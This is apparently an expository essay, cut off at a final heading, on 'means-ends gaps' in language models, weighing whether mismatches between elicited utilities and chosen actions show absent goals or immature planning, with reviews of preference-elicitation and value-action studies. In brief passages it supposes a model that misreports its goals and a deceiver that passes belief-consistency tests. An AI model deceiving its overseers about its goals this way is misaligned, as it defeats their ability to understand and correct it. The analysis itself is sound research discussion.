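# Means-Ends Gaps in Language Models: Absent Goals or Immature Instrumental Reasoning

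## What a means-ends gap is, and two readings of it

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can ask such a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and over many questions the answers tend to form a fairly orderly ranking. The same model also chooses among actions, policies and levels of effort, and those choices often fail to follow from the ranking. A means-ends gap is a mismatch of this kind: between what a model prefers among means, and what its outcome preferences and its causal beliefs together imply that it should prefer. (Words like "prefer" and "choose" describe patterns in a model's answers here. Whether anything more stands behind them is the matter in dispute.)

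The gap has two competing explanations. On the absent-goal reading, the model's ranking of outcomes records judgements or response tendencies and does not function as a set of goals. On the immature-planner reading, the ranking does express goals, but the model does not yet reason from them reliably. Which reading is right affects what happens as models get better at planning. If the model has goals, better planning should bring its behaviour into line with the preferences it now states, including ones nobody meant it to have. If it has none, better planning will improve its performance on the tasks people give it, but the ranking will still not guide its behaviour.

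### From pairwise choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and showed them to 23 models in pairs. Each prompt includes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and permits only the letter A or B as an answer. This forced-choice format excludes answers such as "neither" or "it depends".

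Models do not always answer the same question the same way, and the order of the options can affect their answers. So Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, sampled several answers, and recorded how often the model picked x over y. Under this method, a model that always answers "A" scores 50% on every pair, the same as a model that is indifferent between the options.

A table of percentages is not yet a ranking. To get one, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and not as one fixed number. Outcome o has a mean utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o). The picture is that on each occasion the language model draws one utility for x and one for y, and picks whichever is larger. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) +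 σ²(y), and so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Equal means give 50%. A difference in means of one standard deviation gives 84%, and two give 98%. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed percentages, and the mean μ(o) is then the outcome's elicited utility, written U(o) from here on. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an adaptive rule picks the comparisons likely to be most informative and skips most of the rest.

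The procedure returns a utility for every outcome even if the answers were random, so the utilities are meaningful only where the fit is good. Mazeika and colleagues report that the fit improves with scale. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, since adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, changes none of the predictions. Only the relative sizes of differences in utility are fixed. These are enough for present purposes, but a ranking alone would not be. If we know only that a model ranks first prize over second, we can't tell whether it should take a 70% chance of first prize over a guaranteed second prize.

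### From utilities to a preference over means

A means, in this context, is anything a model could choose that makes some outcomes more likely than others. The standard way to value one is to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, add these up, and subtract whatever cost the means has in itself:

V(m) = Σ P(o | m) · U(o) − c(m)

P(o | m) is the probability that outcome o follows if the model takes means m, and c(m) is the cost of m, in the same units as the utilities. The derived preference is for the means with the higher V. The probabilities have to be the model's own beliefs, not the true probabilities. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) shows why. Someone who wants a gin and tonic pours tonic into a glass of petrol that she takes for gin. She is mistaken about the liquid, but her choice fits her ends and beliefs.

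Take a case with two outcomes, a good one with utility 2 and a bad one with utility 0. Means A leads to the good outcome with probability 0.7, and means B with probability 0.2. Neither costs anything. Then

V(A) = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4
V(B) = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4

The difference is 1. If the variances of the two sum to 1, then by the Thurstonian formula the model should choose A with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. A model that chooses A only 50% of the time has a means-ends gap.

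The 84% prediction depends on the assumed variance. If comparisons between means are noisier than comparisons between outcomes, so that the summed variance is 4, the prediction drops to 69%. At a summed variance of 100, it drops to 54%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a modest sample. So on this one question, a model that has real goals but compares means very noisily could look just like a model with no goals.

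### Gaps in practice

Two recent studies suggest that mismatches of roughly this kind are common. Both compared the values a model professes with the actions it selects, without measuring utilities and probabilities separately. The actions often express a value more than they cause some further outcome. Such actions fit the formula only loosely, although philosophers do count them as means (playing one bar is a means to playing the sonata).

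Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, took 56 values, such as equality, loyalty and social power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. They placed each value in 132 settings, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. For every value in every setting, they used a language model to write one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, producing 7,392 pairs of actions. In separate tasks, seven models then said how far they agreed with the value and chose between the two actions. The chosen action contradicted the stated view in 14% of cases for GPT-4o, the most consistent model, and 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, the least consistent.

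Shen and colleagues put more weight on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of a model's "disagree" statements that reappear in its actions with the share of its "disagree" actions that match such a statement. Scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. These look much worse than a 14 to 19% mismatch, largely because 70 to 80% of all responses were "agree", which lowers F1. They estimate that random guessing would score about 0.3. GPT-3.5-turbo scored below that even though its actions matched its stated views four times in five. In nearly all its mismatches (1,385 of 1,421), it rejected a value and then picked the action expressing it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly made the opposite error, endorsing a value and then not picking the action expressing it.

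Some of the mismatch may also come from errors in the labels. Human annotators checked 90 of the actions and judged 88% correct, so the error rate of about 12% is not far below the mismatch rate. In one example, a model disagreed with social power in the context of work in India, then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to a timeline. Many managers who don't value power do the same. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

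*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses choices that are closer to ordinary decisions. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice and turned them into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions that serve four different values. Ten models answered, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, as did 55 people, 47 of whom passed enough attention checks to be included. The models and people also filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about their values. Huang and colleagues then correlated the value profile from the choices with the one from the questionnaire, each a list of ten scores. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures are rough because each profile has only ten values, so the difference between them may not be meaningful.

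When four of the models in the study were asked to pick the action that best fits a named value, they were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when they were told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, by as much as 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the value of achievement. The models can usually identify which action fits which value, so an inability to do this can't be the main reason for the weak correlation.

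In the scenarios, however, all ten models chose almost identically (pairwise correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and the average human profile correlated with theirs at 0.99. This suggests that the choices depended heavily on the options themselves. In a given family quarrel, proposing a calm conversation may simply be the best advice, whichever value it serves, and a respondent who picks it has not gone against any other value. If so, we can infer less about anyone's goals from the weak correlation than it first appears.

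### The case that the goals are absent

The absent-goal reading starts from what it means to have an end. Immanuel Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are within their power, so far as reason governs their actions. He thought this followed from the concept of willing. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, explains why: to will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and causing something is using means. Wanting something doesn't require intending the means to it. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can coherently want a BMW without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for one.

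The forced-choice question seems to fall on the wanting side of this line, because the model only picks which of two states of the world it would prefer and can't act to bring either about. A model's ends would have to show in its choices among means. If those choices do not track the utilities, then on this view the model never had those ends, rather than having them and failing to pursue them.

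Stated that simply, the argument proves too much, since it implies that nobody could ever fail to take the means to an end they really had. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (Korsgaard, 1997) avoids this by holding that willing an end commits a person to the means, and that people can fail to live up to the commitment. But Korsgaard adds that someone who always fails because of timidity, idleness or depression never really wills an end. Critics reply that this gives a person a reason not to fail too often, but no reason to take the means on any particular occasion. That is a serious problem for an account of why people ought to take the means to their ends. The absent-goal reading, however, needs only a test of whether an agent has ends, and Korsgaard's view roughly provides one. Failure is strong evidence that an agent lacks ends only when it persists across many choices.

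The moral philosopher R. M. Hare's account of "ought" fits language models surprisingly well, and it suggests what elicited utilities might be if they aren't goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, Hare held that a person who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can. If someone says "I know I ought to" and then doesn't, Hare thought that either they are unable to do it, or they are using "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say they ought to.

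A language model has learned from human writing what people call better and worse, so we would expect it to be good at inverted-commas judgements, which report what people value without endorsing it. Such judgements can be coherent. Someone who follows football closely could consistently rank twenty clubs in the order most fans would, without caring who wins. Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that models merely parrot opinions, and take the coherence of models' preferences as a sign of real value systems. Someone who holds the absent-goal reading can accept all their measurements and still dispute that inference.

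### The case that the planner is immature

Hare's position conflicts with ordinary experience. People stay on the couch when they think it is time to get up and grade papers, even though no irresistible force keeps them there. By Donald Davidson's definition, a person shows weakness of will when they do b intentionally, believe that a is open to them, and judge that, all things considered, a would be better. Davidson granted that nobody could prove such actions exist, but thought it absolutely certain that they do. In his account, the "all things considered" judgement is relative to a body of reasons, and a person can reach it without reaching the unconditional judgement that would lead to action. Similarly, a language model could weigh outcomes while the step from there to a choice is missing or unreliable.

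John Broome gives a starker example. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the only escape is through the open window, yet he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has the end and no false beliefs, but he fails to move from the end to the means. Rage, grief or distraction can cause the same failure in anyone.

In the example, we presumably say that the man intends to live, rather than that he has stopped caring, because of evidence from outside the episode, such as how he behaved the day before. On this reading, we likewise need some sign, independent of the failed choices, that a model's elicited utilities guide some of its behaviour before we call them goals. Behaviour alone may not settle the question, since many different pairs of goal and planner can produce the same choices.

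A second ground is the distinction cognitive science draws between competence and performance. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is behavior on a given occasion, which also depends on the format of the task, limits of memory and lapses of attention. A fluent speaker who garbles a long sentence when tired still knows the grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies this distinction to machines and asks when a strange failure reflects a missing capacity and when it is only superficial.

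This distinction applies to means-ends gaps. Choosing the better of two outcomes requires only a comparison, but choosing the better of two means also requires identifying the outcomes each might lead to, estimating their probabilities, and weighting their utilities accordingly. If the prompt allows only a single letter as the answer, the model can't write out these steps, so it would not be surprising if the simpler judgement became reliable well before the longer one. Always picking the first option would also hide a real preference, and averaging over both orders would then produce exactly the 50% in the worked example.

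The human results in Huang and colleagues help this reading too. People's questionnaire answers also predicted their choices badly, and few would conclude that people have no goals. A weak correlation between professed values and choices is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that goals are absent, though this doesn't show that models have goals.

### Explanations that a test has to rule out

Before a gap can count for either reading, it has to be a gap. Several things can pull the choice of A in the worked example away from 84% in a model that has goals and reasons from them without any error:

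1. Mistaken causal beliefs. The experimenter has 0.7 and 0.2 in mind, but the model may believe something else. If it thinks A works half the time and B 45% of the time, the difference in V is 0.1 and it should choose A only 54% of the time.
2. Dislike of the means itself. If A has a cost of 1, then V(A) and V(B) are both 0.4, and 50% is the correct answer. Korsgaard discusses the case where the means are so repugnant that a person decides the end is not worth them, and there is nothing irrational in that.
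3. A goal that a rule outweighs. Korsgaard's view is that an end gives a reason to take the means only if both are permissible. A model that has learned never to deceive may refuse a deceptive A however much it values the outcome.
4. Disbelief that the outcome will follow. A model may accept that A is the better means within the story and doubt that anything real depends on its answer. If it gives a 10% chance to its choice having any effect at all, the difference in V shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the prediction is again 54%.

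Costs and rules have different effects when the stakes change. With a cost of 1 on A, raising the utility of the good outcome from 2 to 4 brings the predicted choice of A back up to 84%, but under an absolute rule the same increase would have no effect. Mistaken beliefs also differ from disbelief, because a model can report the stated probabilities correctly when asked and still treat the exercise as fiction.

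A gap is also harder to identify in an open-ended task than in a choice between A and B, because there may be several means to the same end. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly may be planning to go by sea. Likewise, a model that passes up one good means has shown a gap only if no other means was available.

Even with all of this excluded, the two readings do not cover every possibility. Both treat a model as having one set of utilities, which either are goals or aren't. A model might instead hold a goal in some contexts and not in others. The results of Shen and colleagues are tentative evidence for this. GPT-4o-mini's alignment score was 0.67 in American settings and 0.47 in Philippine ones, and the value of choosing one's own goals showed the largest gap of all in the Philippines but a small one in the United States. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models' choices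 about relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and their choices about work, money and education another. Naming a country in the prompt may change whose opinion the model takes itself to be giving, in which case the differences between countries would be weak evidence about goals. But if a model's goals do depend on context, the question of whether it has a goal needs to specify the context.

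## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a goal from a planner

Both readings explain a model's choices by its goals, if it has any, and its planner, meaning whatever turns goals and beliefs into choices. Nobody observes either directly, and a change in one can always offset a change in the other, leaving the choices the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for a very general class of agents in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with humans, and particularly with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from behaviour, but the proof does not depend on the agent being human.

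### The theorem and its proof

In this setting, an agent picks an action in each state it enters. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A policy π describes what the agent does by specifying one action for each state. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. An ideal planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a biased or forgetful one returns a different policy. An agent is a pair (p, R), which is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

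Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and exactly how each action changes the state, so no further observation of behaviour could help. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

A planner that ignores the goal it is given and always produces the observed behaviour seems contrived, but it shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to serve the agent's goals. Whatever they do, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes their shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

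Some ambiguities about an agent's goal are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward makes no important difference, just as the zero point of elicited utilities is arbitrary. Behaviour in a single environment may not reveal what an agent wants, but if the agent plans perfectly, an observer can solve this by watching it in many environments. If the quality of the planner is also unknown, watching the agent in more environments may not help.

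### Three explanations of one choice

Take the worked example again, in which A leads to the good outcome with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.2. Suppose the model picks B every time, whichever option comes first in the prompt. At least three explanations fit:

- The model wants the good outcome and plans badly. Its planner gets the comparison between A and B backwards.
- The model wants the bad outcome and plans well. If the bad outcome is worth 2 to it and the good one 0, V(A) is 0.6 and V(B) is 1.6, and B is the right choice.
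- The model has no goal here. It has a habit of giving the option with the smaller percentage.

Changing the percentages to 0.9 and 0.6 does not separate the three explanations, since all of them still predict the smaller one. Other changes would rule out the habit as I have described it. If the percentages gave the chance of the bad outcome, a habit of picking the smaller number would predict a different answer from the other two explanations. But a slightly richer habit, such as giving the option less likely to lead to what most people prefer, would match them again. More questions narrow down what the policy is, but the theorem applies even when we know the policy completely.

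Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs of this kind that exist for any policy π. The indifferent planner, p_π, returns π whatever the reward is, and they pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. This is the purest form of the absent-goal reading. The greedy planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and they pair it with R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. In the example, R_π gives 1 to choosing B and 0 to choosing A, so the model wants to choose B and succeeds. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and they pair it with −R_π, which gives −1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so the agent always does what it least wants to do.

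Under the pair (p_g, R_π), any behaviour is perfectly rational, so the fact that a language model's choices maximise *some* utility function is no evidence that the model has goals. We need to restrict which utility functions are allowed.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Most people would reject the degenerate pairs as contrived and look for the simplest explanation of the behaviour. This works for many problems of the same type, but it doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes the pair down. The argument runs as follows:

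1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the policy, and call its length K.
2. Applying p to R yields π, which takes only a short extra piece of program.
3. Given π, another short piece writes down any of the degenerate pairs. For (p_g, R_π), it needs a loop that finds the largest number and the rule "1 for what π does, 0 otherwise".
4. So each degenerate pair has length at most K + c, where c is a small constant, and no compatible pair is much simpler.

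A similar argument covers opposite goals. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then (−p, −R) gives exactly the same policy as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel. The first two explanations in the example are related in this way. The reversed pair takes only a few more characters to describe, so simplicity barely distinguishes a model that wants an outcome from one that wants the reverse.

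Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would accept as true is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because a description of a person's planner has to specify how large each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People's behaviour doesn't settle which part of each choice was the mistake. People from different cultures disagree about this, and one person may change their mind about it.

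This argument has two limits. First, the constant c depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, which has no agreed definition. Second, and more important in practice, researchers never have a model's whole policy. They have thousands of answers and want to predict the rest. R_π can't help with that, because nobody can write down its value for a new question until the model has answered it. Successful prediction of new choices is therefore evidence against some degenerate explanations, but never against the true pair with both signs reversed, which makes the same predictions everywhere.

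### Statements, activations and training histories

We can gather evidence beyond a language model's choices among means by asking it about its goals, examining its internal computations, and finding out how its developers trained it.

A model's statements about its goals are also behaviour, because its policy covers every prompt, including "Which outcome do you want?". Suppose the model in the example answers "the good one" and then picks B. It could be a planner that wants the good outcome but gets the odds backwards, or a competent planner that wants the bad outcome and misreports it. It could also have a habit of repeating what most people would say. Elicited utilities have the same problem, because they are inferred from the model's answers of A or B. To treat them as evidence of a goal, we have to assume that the process behind a model's answers about outcomes is more reliable than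 the process behind its choices among means. That may be true, but we can't establish it from the model's answers, however many we collect.

The theorem does not cover activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Two systems with identical policies can differ internally. For example, one might look up its answers while the other computes expected utilities. But researchers still have to decide which internal pattern counts as a goal. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations, using labels they supply themselves. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that supplying labels brings in outside information and makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief. The same problem presumably applies to goals.

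A training history shows which answers earned reward, but inferring a goal from it requires assuming that the model's goals match what its training rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the equivalent idea for people, that our biases are sensible solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They object that this assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case".

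They call such commitments normative assumptions: beliefs about which goals are likely and about what counts as roughly rational, which observation can't supply. People share enough of them to agree, much of the time, about what other people want. Researchers who infer goals from choices mostly use one of these:

- Noisy rationality. The agent picks better actions more often, with random error. The cost is that a consistent mistake gets recorded as a preference. A model that always underrates indirect means would appear not to care about what they bring about.
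- A list of known biases, such as impatience or short-sighted planning, estimated together with the preferences. Any bias missing from the list becomes a preference.
- A planner learned from tasks where the goal is known. For a language model these would be goals assigned in a prompt, and the cost is having to assume that the model reasons the same way about its own goals, if it has any.

### Fitting a goal to medical decisions

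Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, make the noisy-rationality assumption and test how far it holds. Four models read patients' details and diagnosed a condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in young children. In a separate conversation, each model gave the probability that the patient had the condition.

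The fitted goal consists of three costs: one for a false positive, one for a false negative and one for deferring. If p is the reported probability, the expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP
rule out: p × c_FN
defer: c_defer

Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability that the patient has the condition, ruling it out has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 12.5%, diagnosing it does when p is above 50%, and deferring does in between. The fitting procedure works backwards, from the probabilities at which a model's decisions tend to switch to the penalties that would make it switch there. It needs the probabilities because different penalties can lead to the same decision if the beliefs differ.

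Decisions are noisy, so the procedure uses a logit model, in which the chance of an action falls exponentially as its expected cost rises. For a patient at 30%, the costs above give deferral a 43% chance. Multiplying all three costs by ten raises that chance to 88%, even though the ratios between them stay the same. But as with elicited utilities, doubling the costs and the noise together leaves the probabilities unchanged. Strong preferences with an erratic planner therefore produce the same behaviour as weak preferences with a steady one, so Yamin and colleagues interpret only the ratios.

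They then counted how often each model took the action with the lowest expected cost, given its reported probability. They did this with both the fitted costs and the costs the model gave when asked directly. In another condition, they put the model's reported probability into the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Fitted costs | Costs the model states | Refitted, own probability in prompt |
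|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |

The second column of figures shows a fairly direct means-ends gap. The models often made a different decision from the one implied by their stated costs and stated probability. Picking one of the three actions at random would match the implied decision a third of the time, so GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which matched 24.2% of the time, departed systematically from its stated costs. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a false negative is than a false positive, relative to the costs fitted to their decisions. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general hardly helped.

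The fitted costs do much better, but the procedure chose them to match these decisions. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and the procedure returned a deferral cost near zero. Always deferring is perfectly consistent with a negligible deferral cost, but it is equally consistent with the indifferent planner and no goal at all. A score of 82% would be better evidence of a goal if we knew how far it exceeded the score for always giving the model's most common answer.

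In the last column, the probability in the prompt was the model's own estimate from another conversation. It added no new information about the patient, yet the decisions became more consistent and more decisive. This fits a planner that can use a probability when it is written down but doesn't reliably work one out and apply it unprompted. However, the fitted penalty for deferring also went up. If beliefs and goals were cleanly separate, stating a belief would not change the goal.

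Yamin and colleagues tested this separation more directly by giving the models the true probabilities. They predicted how much each model's decisions should improve if its beliefs changed but its fitted costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they also used the costs refitted after the change, the correlation was 0.75. When they instead told the models which costs to use, predicted and actual improvement correlated at 0.56, although the fitted costs sometimes overshot the target or moved away from it.

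### Whether reported beliefs guide decisions

The cost study's conclusions depend on the reported probabilities. In an earlier paper, Yamin and colleagues asked whether such reports could be the beliefs behind a model's decisions, using the same four models and kinds of diagnosis. They assumed very little about the model's goals, but they did require that the utility of an action depend only on whether the patient is ill, not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, they could assign utility 1 to whatever the model did for each patient, which is R_π again, and explain any behaviour without beliefs. The drawback is that a goal that really did change with context would appear in their tests as a fault in the reported beliefs.

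One test is whether the reported probability reflects all the information the model has about the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for two groups of patients but diagnoses illness only in the first, and the first group turns out to be ill more often. Then the decisions used information missing from the reported probability. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and condition. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting whether patients were ill by 15% on average for Llama and by about 5 or 6% for the others.

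The other test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the data were compatible with no movement at some points, and Llama's decisions about fever moved in the wrong direction. Passing both tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the same decisions. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to failing to falsify the report, and note that a sophisticated enough deceiver would pass.

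Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a model's belief from many answers instead of treating any one report as the belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Three questions asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. They then looked for a single hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief, that would account for all 16 answers. They allowed only simple rules for decoding this number, in which a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely, because a single number can encode anything if the rule is complicated enough.

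For the most capable models, predictions based on the belief inferred from one type of question ranked the model's answers to the other type correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions also held up for new wordings and subject areas, which a list of past answers relabelled as a goal could not have predicted. For the best models, a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models did much worse on most of these measures.

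Their design avoids part of the identification problem because 12 of the 13 decisions came with instructions about the stakes. A model might read that it should say yes if the probability exceeds 33.3%, that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet pays 2 points if the event occurs and costs 1 if it doesn't. For someone who simply maximises expected points, these are the same problem. Since the goal is assigned and the belief is inferred, the planner is the main remaining unknown. Weaker models used different cut-offs for the three versions and often demanded more certainty before accepting a bet, though Smolin and Wilder say this caution could also be a preference. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested.

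The planner seems to improve with capability in simple problems of this type. If so, poor planning can't explain the gaps that remain in capable models, at least for one-step decisions with explicit stakes. We learn little from this about whether the models have goals of their own, because they had to judge the stakes themselves in only one decision per area.

### Goals as whatever predicts best

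Smolin and Wilder take their test from interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind. They quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) formulation, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. On this standard, there is no further fact about what a model wants beyond its complete pattern of behaviour.

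In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the standard is a normative assumption that fixes the planner. Because it treats the system as rational, it rules out the explanation that a model wants the good outcome but chooses actions that work against it. It doesn't by itself rule out R_π, and it may be too permissive in other ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of the view might attribute beliefs and desires to a thermometer. Daniel Dennett replies that such an attribution counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This condition also rules out attributing the fitted costs to the model that always defers, because "it always defers" predicts everything that those costs predict.

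One competing explanation of what language models do is that they pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version of this explanation but argue that it is hard to sustain when a model introduces a new name for something, because the name can't have got its reference from the training text. On the absent-goal reading, the utilities elicited from a model likewise reproduce human opinion. To reject that reading on Dennett's terms, we would need to show that the utilities predict the model's choices among means better than a good summary of human opinion does.

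Prediction may be only partly successful, as it was in the medical study, and "sufficiently well" doesn't specify how accurate it must be. If the misses look random, an interpretationist can treat them as noise and keep the attribution, perhaps as a matter of degree. Systematic misses are harder to explain away. Suppose a model reliably takes direct means to an outcome and ignores indirect ones. The hypothesis that it rationally pursues the outcome predicts only the direct cases correctly, while the hypothesis that it wants to perform a certain kind of helpful action predicts both, so the standard favours the second. We might have preferred to say that the model wants the outcome and can't yet plan in several steps, but strict interpretationism makes this hard to justify. An interpretationist could relax the standard to "as rational as its abilities allow", but would then have to establish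 those abilities separately, which again raises the problem of choosing a planner.

Partial success could also come from pooling conversations that have different goals. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are each tied to a conversation and its memory, not to the model as a whole. The prefix leaves open whether these are real mental states. Smolin and Wilder found some evidence that conversations differ. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If goals vary between conversations in the same way, a single set of utilities for the whole model would predict its choices badly even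 if its choices within each conversation were quite coherent.

Other philosophers require more than prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Under a standard like theirs, even perfect prediction of a model's behaviour would not settle whether it has goals without an examination of its internals. Such a standard also gives the immature-planner reading a basis that strict interpretationism does not, because a goal could be present inside the network even if the model's choices failed to follow from it.

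## Whether stated utilities carry over from outcomes to their causes

If a model wants Bob to be promoted and believes that hard work leads to promotions, it should prefer a world in which Bob works hard, even if it doesn't care about hard work for its own sake. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' elicited utilities follow this pattern. They found that the pattern becomes clearer in more capable models and took this as a sign that goal-directed planning is emerging. We would expect the same trend if means-ends gaps come from immature instrumental reasoning. But a model could also rate hard work highly because people usually write about it as a good thing, without reasoning about its consequences.

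### How orderly the utilities are

Mazeika and colleagues tested how well utilities describe each model's preferences by fitting them to some of its choices and using them to predict the rest. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's remaining choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. For the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Across models, prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The trends with scale described in the paper are mostly trends with MMLU score.

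Indifference probably explains some of the remaining disorder. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, so it seems to default to "A" when two options are about equally good.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the elicitation on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. Even the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%. These newer models therefore also have orderly utilities. No published work seems to have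 repeated the instrumentality test on newer models.

### The instrumentality experiment

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 two-step Markov processes, which are sets of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each process has two starting states and two end states. In one, if Bob works hard to get a promotion, he has a 70% chance of getting it, with a higher salary, and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't work hard, the chances are 20% and 80%. Means A and B in the worked example have the same probabilities.

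The researchers elicited the model's utilities for the states and looked for the value function that best fit them. A value function assigns a reward to each end state, r_good and r_bad, and values each starting state by weighting these rewards by their probabilities, as in the worked example with A and B.

The instrumentality loss is the distance between the model's utilities and the closest value function. The loss is zero if the model values the starting states purely as means and agrees with the probabilities.

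The loss fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.56. MMLU scores therefore account for about 31% of the variation in the loss, so the trend is real but fairly loose. As a control, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The losses were higher, and the downward trend disappeared (correlation 0.13). The charts for the two conditions cover similar ranges, about 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.15 to 0.5, which suggests that the difference is mostly among the more capable models.

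The February 2025 paper does not specify the formula for the loss, how the researchers chose the probabilities, or whether the models saw them. The interpretation of a given loss depends on the formula, and the interpretation of the control depends on whether the models saw the probabilities.

### What a good fit can and cannot distinguish

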